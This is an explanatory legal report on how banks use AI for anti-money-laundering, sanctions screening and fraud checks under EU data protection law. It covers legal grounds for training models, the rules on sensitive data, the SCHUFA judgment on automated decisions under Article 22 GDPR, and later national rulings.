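# AI in Financial and Corporate Compliance under EU Data Protection Law: Automated Decisions, Human Review and the Right to an Explanation

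## How compliance systems work and which data protection rules apply

Compliance is the work a company does to stay within the law. In a bank, much of it concerns financial crime. Staff must identify customers, refuse to deal with people and firms under sanctions, watch payments for signs of money laundering or fraud, and report suspicions to the authorities. European Union law places most of these duties on "obliged entities", which include banks, payment firms, life insurers, crypto-asset businesses, accountants and estate agents. Companies of every kind also check their own employees for fraud and misconduct.

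Software has done part of compliance work for decades, and a growing share of that software is artificial intelligence (AI). The output of these systems can lead to someone losing an account, a payment or a job. Because the systems process information about people, they fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, the EU's general law on personal data. The GDPR applies even when a company is carrying out a duty under another law.

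Anti-money laundering duties now come from national laws that implement an EU directive. From 10 July 2027, most of them will come directly from the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR), Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which also has its own rule on decisions made with AI. The EU has also set up an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will directly supervise forty large financial institutions from 2028, after a first selection in 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA issues single programming document for 2026-2028* (2026). National supervisors remain in charge of the rest.

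### One customer's path through the checks

Compliance products combine three kinds of technology. A fixed rule is a condition written by a person, such as "raise an alert if cash deposits exceed €10,000 in a week". A machine-learned score is a number that a model calculates from patterns in past data; developers choose the data and the method, and the training process sets the weights. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, interprets and produces text. These technologies differ considerably in how easily anyone can reconstruct a result. An auditor can read the conditions of a fixed rule directly. The book chapter *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023) points out that a neural network may have hundreds of millions of connections, each contributing a small amount to the result.

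An imaginary customer, a self-employed furniture importer, applies for a business account through a bank's app. The bank must first identify her, verify her identity and learn what she wants the account for. Lawyers call these checks customer due diligence. She photographs her passport and films her face. Neural networks compare the two images and look for signs of forgery, while fixed rules check simpler things such as the expiry date. If she trades through a company, the bank must also find out who owns it, and a language model can pull the owners' names out of registry documents. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, warns in its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025) that criminals also use AI to forge documents and use deepfakes to get past identity checks.

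The bank then screens her by comparing her name with lists of people under sanctions and of politically exposed persons, meaning holders of prominent public office and those close to them. Names have many spellings, especially across alphabets, so the software scores how similar two names are and treats pairs above a fixed threshold as possible matches. A learned model may then rank the matches using date of birth or nationality. In adverse-media screening, the bank searches for news reports that connect her with crime. Language models suit this task because the hard part is working out whether an article concerns her or a namesake, and whether it describes a suspect or a witness. The EBA notes that banks often cannot implement EU sanctions packages with standard screening tools. Some sanctions, such as a ban on trade in certain goods, do not come as lists of names, so better name-matching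 software would not help enforce them.

The bank then assigns her a risk rating, which determines how often it will repeat the checks and how closely it will watch her payments. The traditional method is to add up points for facts such as the countries she trades with and heavy use of cash. Logistic regression, one of the simplest machine learning models, also adds up weighted facts about the customer, but it learns the weights from past cases and converts the total into a probability. More complex models let the facts interact, so that a payment from a given country might raise the score of a new account but not an old one. Language models play a smaller role here, mainly turning her written description of the business into categories that the score can use.

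Six months later she receives four large payments from a new buyer abroad and sends most of the money on within a day. Transaction monitoring is meant to detect this pattern. A fixed rule that flags money passing quickly through an account would catch it. A learned model would compare the payments with her own history or with those of similar businesses, and might or might not flag them. Graph tools map the links between her account and others. Fraud detection runs alongside these checks in real time and can stop a payment before it leaves the bank, whereas a search for laundering can cover weeks of past transactions.

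If the pattern crosses a threshold, the system raises an alert. An analyst then reviews the customer's file and earlier payments, may ask the customer for invoices, and either closes the alert or escalates it. Most alerts turn out to be false. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* reports a belief in the field that more than 98% of alerts from rule-based systems are false. A machine-learning model can rank alerts so that analysts see the most likely cases first, and a language model can summarise the file and draft the analyst's report.

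The bank can send a confidential suspicious transaction report to the national financial intelligence unit, delay or block the payment, close the account, or do several of these at once. It has to end the relationship if it cannot complete the required checks, so a closure may result from a missing document rather than a suspicion. The law forbids the bank from telling her about the report (the tipping-off ban), so she may learn only that a payment is late or that her account has been closed.

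### How many institutions use AI for this work

Most published figures count banks that use AI for any purpose. In September 2025 the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) put that share at 92% of EU banks, with the other 8% testing or discussing it. It lists uses including identity verification, detection of laundering patterns, risk profiling and fraud detection, but gives no separate percentage for any of them. For the large banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB), a consultancy's digest, iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), cites a speech by the ECB's Pedro Machado that gives a figure of over 85%, also for AI of any kind.

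For fraud detection alone, a rough estimate is that about a third of large banks had AI in live use. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) records meetings with 13 banks between May and August 2025. Ten of them used AI to detect fraud, and the ECB puts those ten at about 26% of the large banks that reported such systems in live use, which implies a total of roughly 38. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) gives 110 as the number of large banks in the 2024 supervisory data. The estimate assumes that both figures refer to the same year. It is also more than a year old, and the same data showed strong growth between 2023 and 2024.

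Those 13 banks used fairly conventional technology. Singh and colleagues found mainly models built from decision trees, with neural networks used chiefly for fraud, and no bank let a model keep learning after deployment. All the banks kept people involved in fraud detection, but the ECB says that in some cases this meant only oversight after the fact, for instance when a customer complained. A bank can truthfully say it has a "human in the loop" whether people are involved before a payment is stopped or only afterwards, but the difference is large for the customer.

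The evidence on banks' use of language models conflicts. In autumn 2024, according to the EBA's opinion, around 10% of EU banks were testing general-purpose AI, which includes language models, for uses such as anti-money-laundering work. A year later, the EBA reported that 55% of surveyed banks already used general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes, and it listed detecting and notifying suspicious or fraudulent activity as the first use. Yet none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI to detect fraud. The ECB's sample was small, and the EBA's category is broad enough to include an assistant that only tells a customer about an alert raised by another system. It seems safest to assume that in 2025 banks used language models more often for supporting tasks, such as drafting, summarising and customer contact, than for the scoring itself. AI has moved quickly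 since, so these surveys may understate present use.

Across 2023 and 2024, supervisors found 277 material weaknesses linked to compliance technology, spread over more than half of the institutions in the EBA's database, according to an EBA report. The accompanying press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), says that over half of the serious compliance failures in the database involved improper use of such technology, which is slightly different from what the report supports. Institutions enter the database because a supervisor has already found something wrong, so the figure cannot show how often the tools fail in general. The reasons supervisors gave are more informative: 55% saw a significant risk in outsourcing, 46% saw one in automation without adequate safeguards, and 36% said that firms lacked the necessary skills. The report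 also describes a review of a small number of supervisory colleges for financial technology firms, in which the authorities that oversee a cross-border firm share information. These firms often had too few staff to handle the alerts, and in some cases the staff lacked the skill to analyse them properly. Fast-growing firms appeared particularly exposed to both problems.

### What bank and IT managers said

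Surveys of this kind do not show why a bank chooses one type of system over another. In *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024) asked 12 people why in September and October 2022: seven managers of Ukrainian banks, two from Ukraine's central bank, and three from IT firms in Estonia, Poland and Ukraine.

For transaction monitoring, the banks preferred simple tools, namely fixed rules, logistic regression and graph databases. A person decided on each payment that the system flagged. The managers' main reason for this preference was that laws and sanctions lists kept changing, during the war sometimes weekly, and a bank's own IT staff can rewrite a rule quickly. One large bank released new monitoring rules at least every two weeks. Banks were also wary of complex models from outside suppliers, which they could not easily inspect or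 change. The same banks adopted complex AI much more readily in marketing and customer service.

The study's interviewees agreed that a monitoring model should be as explainable as possible, because the employee who handles the alert has to understand it, and some systems display the reasons for each flag. But when Turksen and colleagues asked respondents to rate a list of considerations for these systems, explainability and human control both ranked among the ten least important, while accuracy and privacy were near the top. Managers hardly mentioned customers when discussing explainability, and they may value an explanation as a working aid for staff rather than as something they owe to anyone else.

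The same gap may explain a remark by a manager at one large state-owned bank, who said that customers did complain about AI results, but mostly about consumer credit and credit limits, and not about financial monitoring. Monitoring may make few mistakes, but it is equally possible that customers do not complain because nobody has told them they were flagged.

Twelve interviews are too few to represent European banking, and Ukraine is outside the EU, so the GDPR did not bind these banks in the same way as EU banks. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released. However, the preference for simple, in-house models broadly matches what the 13 banks told the ECB three years later.

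### The GDPR's terms and principles

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom it calls the data subject. The importer's passport and payments are personal data, and so are the risk score and alerts that the bank produces about her. The definition covers information about a company's directors and owners, but not information about the company itself. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as reliability or behaviour. Customer risk scoring is a clear example.

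The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it is responsible for the processing. An organisation that processes data on the controller's behalf is a processor. A bank that runs a vendor's screening software is usually the controller and the vendor its processor, though the roles can shift if the vendor starts to decide for itself why and how to process the data.

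Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles that govern all processing. Processing must be lawful, which means that it needs one of the legal grounds the GDPR lists, and it must be fair and transparent to the person concerned. Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for specified purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. For example, a bank may not turn its money-laundering file on the importer into a marketing profile. Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. This principle is hard to apply to machine learning, because developers often improve a model by giving it more data and cannot always tell beforehand which data will help.

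The accuracy principle requires data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date, so a false match with a sanctioned namesake is a data protection problem. The accountability principle requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with all the other principles. Practice looks weak here, since only a few of the 13 banks told the ECB that they effectively applied their data management standards and adjusted them to AI models. Singh and colleagues add that a few banks seemed unable to see fully how some of their models reached results. A bank in that position will have trouble demonstrating that those models comply.

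Article 22(1) of the GDPR is the central provision for AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision produces "legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". The courts must decide whether a blocked payment or a high risk score meets that test.

Articles 13 to 15 give people the information they need to use the right. Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from the person, Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, as in a news search, and Article 15 lets the person request the data at any later time. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 22 permits such decisions only in limited circumstances and requires safeguards,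 which generally include the chance to have a person intervene and to contest the result. Together, the four articles should allow the importer to find out that a machine closed her account, learn how it reached that decision, and contest it. Much of this does not apply if an analyst really made the decision, so the analyst's role must be established.

### The risk on both sides

The managers whom Turksen and colleagues interviewed knew that a missed payment leads to a fine, as does doing something incorrectly. They were not speaking specifically about data protection, but their description fits banks in the EU well, because a company can break one law by checking too little and another by checking in the wrong way.

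Companies that check too little face large, public penalties. A British court fined NatWest £264.8 million in 2021 for failing to monitor a customer's accounts properly. Around €200 billion in suspicious payments went through Danske Bank's Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, and Turksen and colleagues write that the bank's risk assessment tool had wrongly left out high- and medium-risk customers. But breaching the GDPR's principles or a person's rights can also cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

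Compliance officers have more reason to worry about missing a suspicious payment than about wrongly flagging a customer. An investigator can find the missed payment in the bank's records years later, whereas a customer harmed by a wrong flag may not know that it exists. It is therefore safer for the bank to flag doubtful cases and to keep more data in case a supervisor asks for it. There is some evidence that the harm from excessive caution is shrinking. In an EBA survey of national authorities, which did not cover customers, 80% said that unwarranted "de-risking", where banks drop whole groups of customers to avoid risk, was declining or no longer a problem in their country.

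The two bodies of law do not always conflict. A third of the same authorities saw significant risks when firms deploy compliance tools without testing them properly, or cannot explain them or show that they work. A data protection authority would object to the same tools. Cases are harder when a system works reasonably well and the bank has good reason to keep its workings secret, but the importer still wants to know why she lost her account.

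## The legal ground for running AI on customers' data

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for processing personal data. The first is the person's consent. The next four apply when the processing is necessary for a contract with that person, for a legal obligation on the company, to protect someone's life, or for a public task. The sixth is the legitimate interests of the company or a third party, unless the person's own interests and rights override them. The company needs a ground for each operation, so a bank that scores a furniture importer's payments and later trains a new model on them has to justify the scoring and the training separately.

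Compliance teams mainly rely on legal obligation, Article 6(1)(c), and legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f). The other grounds are poorly suited to compliance work. A customer can withdraw consent at any time, and a money launderer would have reason to do so. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepts the contract ground only when the processing is objectively indispensable to what the customer signed up for, and a bank can run an account without training a model. The public task ground applies mostly to public bodies.

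The legal ground the bank relies on affects whether the importer can object to its use of her data. If the ground is legitimate interest, she can object, and the bank must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. She has no right to object if the bank relies on a legal obligation.

### Does a duty to monitor cover the use of AI?

In *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT*, a paper on anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism, Roussos and Hajduk (2025) argue that legal obligation is the wrong ground for training AI on customers' data. Article 6(1)(c) covers only processing that is necessary for compliance with a legal obligation. They accept that the law obliges banks to collect and assess customer data, so this ground can cover the checks themselves, but no law obliges a bank to use AI for them. In their view, the ground would cover AI only if the law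 named it or described a task that nobody could do without it. Roussos and Hajduk write that banks adopt AI to save staff and time and could meet their duties by other means, so training an AI system is not necessary for compliance.

A method should not have to be compulsory for the legal obligation ground to cover it. Anti-money laundering law mostly requires a result and leaves the method to the bank, so on a strict reading the ground would cover no method at all. Even a fixed rule that raises an alert at €10,000 is optional, yet few lawyers would say that a bank needs a different ground to run one. Under Recital 45 of the GDPR, one law may also be a sufficient basis for several processing operations. A large bank cannot have people read every payment, so its duty to monitor must include some automated means, and the real dispute is over which ones.

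That depends on how strictly "necessary" is read. In *Huber*, a 2008 case about a German central register of foreign nationals, Advocate General Poiares Maduro advised the Court that processing is not necessary if an alternative would work adequately, even if less effectively. The Court was less strict and accepted a central register that held only the data needed and made the law more effective in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities agree common positions, cites both the Advocate General's opinion and the judgment in a footnote. The test for legitimate interest in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is whether less intrusive alternatives would work "just as effectively".

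On the Advocate General's reading, a bank probably could not use a model that processes more data if fixed rules already satisfy the supervisor. The bank could defend the model on the Court's reading by showing that it detects money laundering the rules miss. Lower staff costs alone would be a weak justification on either reading.

Supervisors have begun to expect firms at least to consider AI. In June 2026 AMLA published draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) calls this monitoring "a core requirement of the AMLR". According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms may monitor manually, automatically or with a mixture of the two, but they should assess whether machine learning or similar tools would improve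 detection.

The Dutch campaign group Privacy First (2026) reads one point of the draft as requiring firms to use automated tools unless that is impossible, and wants AMLA to delete that point. Accountancy Europe asked AMLA not to create an expectation that firms will adopt costly automated systems that do not suit their business. Both responses suggest that firms may feel pushed towards automation. But a duty to consider AI is weaker than a duty to use it, and guidelines can only clarify the AMLR, as Privacy First points out. AMLA planned to issue the final version in the last quarter of 2026.

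For the use of a model, the reply to Roussos and Hajduk seems better than their argument, because scoring the importer's payments is the monitoring that the law requires, whatever software does it. A large bank has a good case for relying on legal obligation if it can document why simpler tools fall short, but an accountant with forty clients does not, because the accountant could read the files instead.

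### Training on past files and alerts

Training is harder to justify as a legal obligation. When the bank trains a model on the importer's payments, it is using her history to build a tool that will mostly assess other people, not to monitor her.

Training a model on customers' data still has some link to the duty. According to CMS, AMLA's draft tells firms to review their monitoring regularly in light of its past performance and the outcomes of earlier escalations and reports. A bank that replays last year's alerts to find a better threshold is following that draft, and training a model on the same alerts is somewhat similar. But training usually takes much more data about many more people, so legitimate interest is the safer ground for it, provided the bank passes a three-step test.

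The bank must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, which is easy to do. The EDPB's examples of such an interest include developing an AI system to detect fraudulent behaviour. Recital 150 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the AMLR, notes that all member states recognise the fight against money laundering as an important public interest.

The bank must then show that training on personal data is necessary. The EDPB considers the processing unnecessary if a model that uses no personal data could achieve the same purpose. Roussos and Hajduk argue that these tools reach their full capability only with personal data, and that good data make them more accurate and less biased. They do not test this, and in their conclusion they suggest exploring synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). A bank would have to measure for itself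 how much worse detection is without real records.

The last step is to balance the bank's interest against the customers' interests and rights, and its result is much less certain. Payments can reveal where someone travels and even, as Roussos and Hajduk note, an addiction. Customers probably expect their bank to look for money laundering, but they may not expect it to train its software on their records. According to the EDPB, mentioning the training in the privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. The bank's case is weaker for data it took from news reports or collected before such tools were common. In the bank's favour, customers also benefit when it catches criminals, and it can easily write to them about the training.

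Roussos and Hajduk conclude that the outcome of the balancing test depends on the safeguards, and they take most of theirs from the EDPB's list. The list includes replacing names with codes, differential privacy (adding random noise so that no one person's record noticeably changes the result), a waiting period before training, and an unconditional opt-out. Measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards in the test.

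An unconditional right to opt out of model training is poorly suited to detecting money laundering. Confirmed cases are rare, and the people behind them have the most reason to remove their records. If the bank refused only the customers it had reported, the refusal could tip them off. The bank would probably have to treat every request alike and accept some loss of useful data. Customers who opted out of training would still be monitored.

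The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make this problem more pressing. It would state in the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI, subject to the usual balancing test, but would also give people an unconditional right to object.

A bank can probably train on past customer files, but not on all of them or indefinitely. Recital 153 of the AMLR sets the retention period at five years after the relationship ends, with up to five more if an authority asks in a particular case. After that, the bank must delete the files or make them truly anonymous, even if a longer history would improve its model.

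The trained model may contain personal data. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting a person's training data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. A logistic regression with thirty weights would probably meet that standard, but a language model trained on analysts' case notes might reproduce a customer's name.

Past alerts need more care, because they record suspicions, mostly about customers who did nothing wrong. The bank often never finds out whether a reported customer committed a crime, so a model trained on analysts' decisions predicts what analysts would decide. That may be useful for ranking alerts, but a bank that labels every reported customer a money launderer is recording something it does not know, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's accuracy principle.

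If a bank trains a model unlawfully, authorities can fine it and order it to erase the data or, where proportionate, the model itself. The breach can also count against the bank when it relies on legitimate interest to use the model. The EDPB considers that the breach should not affect later use if the model is truly anonymous.

### Sensitive and criminal data

The EDPB's opinion does not cover the rules on sensitive data, which are especially important for payment records. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions, and to data about criminal convictions and offences. To process either, the bank needs specific permission as well as an Article 6 ground, and legitimate interest does not provide that permission.

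From July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR) will let obliged entities process special category data and data on criminal convictions and offences, but only as far as "strictly necessary" for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing (European Union, *Article 76 Processing of personal data*, 2024, paragraph 1).

Roussos and Hajduk leave special categories of data out of their analysis because the identity details that customers must provide include none. That is reasonable for an application form, but raw payment histories will almost always contain sensitive data, such as a monthly gift to a mosque or a bill from a fertility clinic. In a 2023 judgment that the EDPB quotes, the Court considered companies that collect sensitive and non-sensitive data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time. It held that the GDPR prohibits processing the whole set if it contains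 even one sensitive item and no exception applies.

A bank that trains AI on payment references and recipients that reveal religion or health will need Article 76(1) as well as an Article 6 ground. It should expect to explain why it did not remove those details first.

Under Article 76(2), the bank must tell customers that it may process special categories of data to comply with the AMLR. The data must come from reliable sources and be accurate and up to date, and the bank must keep them highly secure. It may not use them to take decisions that would lead to biased or discriminatory outcomes. That ban should rule out most uses of religion as one factor among many, though Recital 152 might seem to allow them because it warns only against decisions based "solely" on sensitive data that have no bearing on the risk.

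Article 76(3) applies the same conditions to criminal data and adds two more. The data must relate to money laundering, terrorist financing or a predicate offence, meaning the crime that produced the money. An old conviction for drunk driving would normally be irrelevant. The bank must also have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. It could not do so using adverse-media software that turns every article about the importer into a single "crime risk" score without recording whether a court convicted her.

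### One model for fraud detection and marketing

Article 76(4) limits what a bank may do with the data afterwards. The bank may process personal data "on the basis of this Regulation" only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and not in any way incompatible with those purposes. It may not use the data commercially. The current directive contains a similar ban, so banks may not do this before July 2027 either.

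Suppose the importer's bank wants to train one model on all the data it holds about her. The model would estimate how likely each payment is to be fraudulent and how likely she is to accept a loan.

The bank cannot use the customer's due diligence file or any money-laundering alerts in the loan estimate. She explained where her money came from because the law required it, and using her answers to sell her a loan is plainly commercial. Article 76(4) contains no exception for consent. The bank might argue that consent is a separate basis outside the AMLR, but this argument looks weak because recital 151 says that further processing for commercial purposes should be "strictly prohibited".

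Her payment records are different because the bank also holds them to run her account. The ban does not prevent the bank from using them in marketing just because the monitoring system uses them too, but the bank would still need a legal ground. Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, but if she objects, the bank must stop without weighing its interests against hers. Detailed profiling of her spending may also go beyond what she expects, in which case the bank would need her consent. Article 76(1) gives the bank no permission to use sensitive data for sales.

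Fraud detection is a closer case. Fraud often produces the money that criminals launder, so some fraud checks serve the purposes of the AMLR. But stopping a thief from using the importer's stolen card mainly protects her and the bank from a loss. The bank could rely on legitimate interest for that, but it would have to show that reusing compliance data is compatible with the purpose it collected them for. Compatibility seems plausible for a passport copy in a case of identity theft, and less so for a statement about her family's wealth.

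A firm cannot maintain these distinctions if it trains a single model for both purposes. Even if the marketing team never sees an alert, the weights learned from alerts can affect the loan estimate. The training itself would therefore be commercial processing of compliance data. Deleting the alerts afterwards would not undo that processing, and the original training would not become lawful even if the finished model were anonymous.

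The bank can share code between the two projects, but it needs separate training data and separate models. Article 76(5) of the AMLR further limits the input data for a model used for decisions under that regulation. The bank also has to keep the results apart. For example, a sales team that drops customers with a high money-laundering rating from a loan campaign is using compliance data to decide whom to sell to. The bank could call this risk control, but it would have to explain why a marketing campaign needed the rating.

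## What counts as an automated decision

A legal ground for running a model on the importer's data does not necessarily allow the bank to automate decisions about her. Article 22(1) of the GDPR restricts such automation when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

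If one condition is missing, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) gives the example of the Spanish bank Caixabank. In January 2021 Spain's data protection authority found that Caixabank took no automated decisions, because its employees used their own judgement when they set credit and prices from customer profiles. The authority still fined the bank €6 million, partly because it had not properly told customers about the profiles.

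Whether Article 22 applies does not depend on the type of software, so a compliance team cannot avoid it by choosing fixed rules over machine learning. In 2019 the Finnish data protection authority applied Article 22 to Svea Ekonomi, a lender whose system turned down credit applicants because of their age alone.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies these credit scores to banks and other businesses. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

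A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, as Nathan Genicot recounts in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the actual decisions.

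The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court ruled that it can on 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court considered the word broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The second condition was undisputed, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the question referred to the Court described it as automated. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low (paragraph 48). A score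 with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, even if the bank issues the refusal.

The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have taken no automated decision. The lender might have to explain its refusal, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant might be unable to find out from either company. The Court thought that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get around Article 22.

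The judgment also ended a dispute about how Article 22 works. Most scholars read it as a ban, but according to Mike a minority saw a right that people had to invoke. The Court held that the article lays down "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not the person complains. This matters a great deal in compliance because customers often do not know that a system has flagged them. A bank now needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) before it turns the system on, whereas on the minority's reading it could have carried on until somebody objected.

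### How much weight a score must carry

The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. It described a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, a score that plays "a determining role", and refusals "in almost all cases". These are different standards, since a lender could draw strongly on a score and still override it in a third of cases. The German text, which is authentic because German was the language of the case, uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than "strongly".

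The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure, because a lender that checks every applicant independently and usually agrees with an accurate score will have much the same rate as a lender that copies the score. The finding from Wiesbaden covered only low scores. A lender may still be free to refuse an applicant with a high score for other reasons, so the same scoring system can determine the outcome for some applicants and only inform it for others.

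Genicot objects in Verfassungsblog that whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the buyer does with it. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it cannot know how a landlord, an employer or an insurer will use the score. Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. United States law already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. Treating every score as a decision would be simpler to apply, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 22, because a score that nobody uses does not significantly affect anyone.

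Later courts have continued to make the test depend on how a score is used. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the Court of Justice did not presume that SCHUFA scores generally determine lending. The Court left national courts to find the facts in each case. When OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, the administrative court ruled that SCHUFA had infringed her right of access, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

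Other German courts disagreed about who must prove what. In April 2025 the regional court LG Bayreuth (2025) found for a consumer and ordered an agency to explain its scores. Two months later the appeal court OLG Nürnberg (2025) put the burden of proof on the consumer. It also set a demanding test for a significant effect, under which courts consider whether the contract concerns an area that matters to how the person lives, and whether the service is unavailable on the market even on clearly worse terms.

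*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the question of proof on 21 October 2026. A man had received a letter from SCHUFA listing the scores it had sent to businesses over the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, his stated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more and considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed him.

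The federal court set that order aside and sent the case back. It agreed that calculating a score is already a decision. But in its view the effect is significant only if a third party relies decisively on the score when entering into, performing or ending a contract. The man's letter also contained a "basic score", which SCHUFA says it never sends to anyone. If that is true, the basic score fails the third condition.

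The court then made the condition much easier to prove. The person has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that an adverse contractual decision followed close in time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless the agency rebuts this. Pfitzer notes that the ruling departs from stricter decisions by six appeal courts, including Nuremberg's. SCHUFA's side could not rely on banks' duty under banking law to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. A bank could expect the same answer if it argued that the law requires it to assess money-laundering risk itself.

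Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can see how the system works only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of it. The objection is fair about the right of access but applies less to the prohibition, which a data protection authority can enforce without waiting for a customer to sue. Hubrig also mentions a new scoring provision in Germany's data protection act, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, so the German position may change again.

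Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar view in June 2026, holding that the third condition is met where a score plays a decisive role in someone else's decision (gesetzefinden.at, 2026). datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority had already prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consents.

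### Choosing whom to investigate

A credit score usually comes just before the final decision, but most compliance software is used earlier, to select people for staff to examine. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) considered this kind of software in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, its October 2024 advice to the Dutch government.

The advice concerned income tax. The tax office checks every return against a set of selection rules. If a return triggers none of them, the system issues the assessment automatically. If it triggers one, an official may examine the return first. Banks monitor transactions in much the same way.

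The Dutch authority considers selecting someone for a check to be a decision in itself, because it takes "decision" to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The selection is also profiling if the rule rests on a general assumption about risk. For example, selecting returns above a certain amount because problems tend to occur there is profiling, but selecting the same returns because a statutory rate applies to them is not. On this reading, a fixed rule that raises an alert at €10,000 in cash profiles the importer even though a person wrote the rule. A system that marks 1% of cases as risky also profiles the customers in the other 99%, as low-risk.

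Whether a flag counts as an automated decision therefore depends nearly entirely on its effects. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that a person is normally not significantly affected by having to answer questions, by waiting longer or by a routine check that they could expect. It also does not count a higher chance that the check will reveal a mistake as a significant effect. The assessment changes if the system stores the flag or shares it for other uses, if the flag leads to repeated checks, or if it substantially raises the chance of something serious. For example, one full audit is acceptable, but a full audit every year because of the first flag may not be.

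Under the advice, an authority may let software select cases without a specific law authorising it if an official who understands the selection reviews each case before it has significant consequences for anyone. The authority must also test the rules for discrimination, before use and periodically afterwards, and tell people about the selection.

The Portuguese authority took a less favourable view of a similar design in May 2021. Mike describes a university that planned to use exam software to give each student a fraud score, which professors would use to decide whether to investigate. The university argued that the professors made the decisions. The authority disagreed, because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and might routinely confirm them. The two positions are compatible, because software may choose whom to investigate if the investigator can really reach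 a different view, and the Portuguese authority doubted that the professors could.

The Dutch advice is harder to reconcile with the German federal court's ruling. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether a type of decision could significantly affect people, whereas the German court asks whether a company actually relied on the score in a decision about the person concerned. The Dutch authority was advising on whether the state may run a system, and the German court was ruling on one man's request for an explanation, but both were interpreting the same words in Article 22(1). The Dutch approach is more workable for a bank planning a new system, because the bank cannot comply with a ban whose scope becomes clear only after each customer has or has not suffered harm. The Court of Justice may eventually have to choose between the two approaches.

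The Dutch advice concerns public bodies and does not bind any court. The authority also did not investigate how the tax office's system works in practice. Its reading of Article 22 should still apply to banks, because the text is the same for banks and public bodies.

### Applying the conditions to a bank's systems

The cases above are mostly about credit, and the Dutch advice is about tax, so applying them to sanctions hits or account closures means arguing by analogy. That argument is stronger for some outputs than for others.

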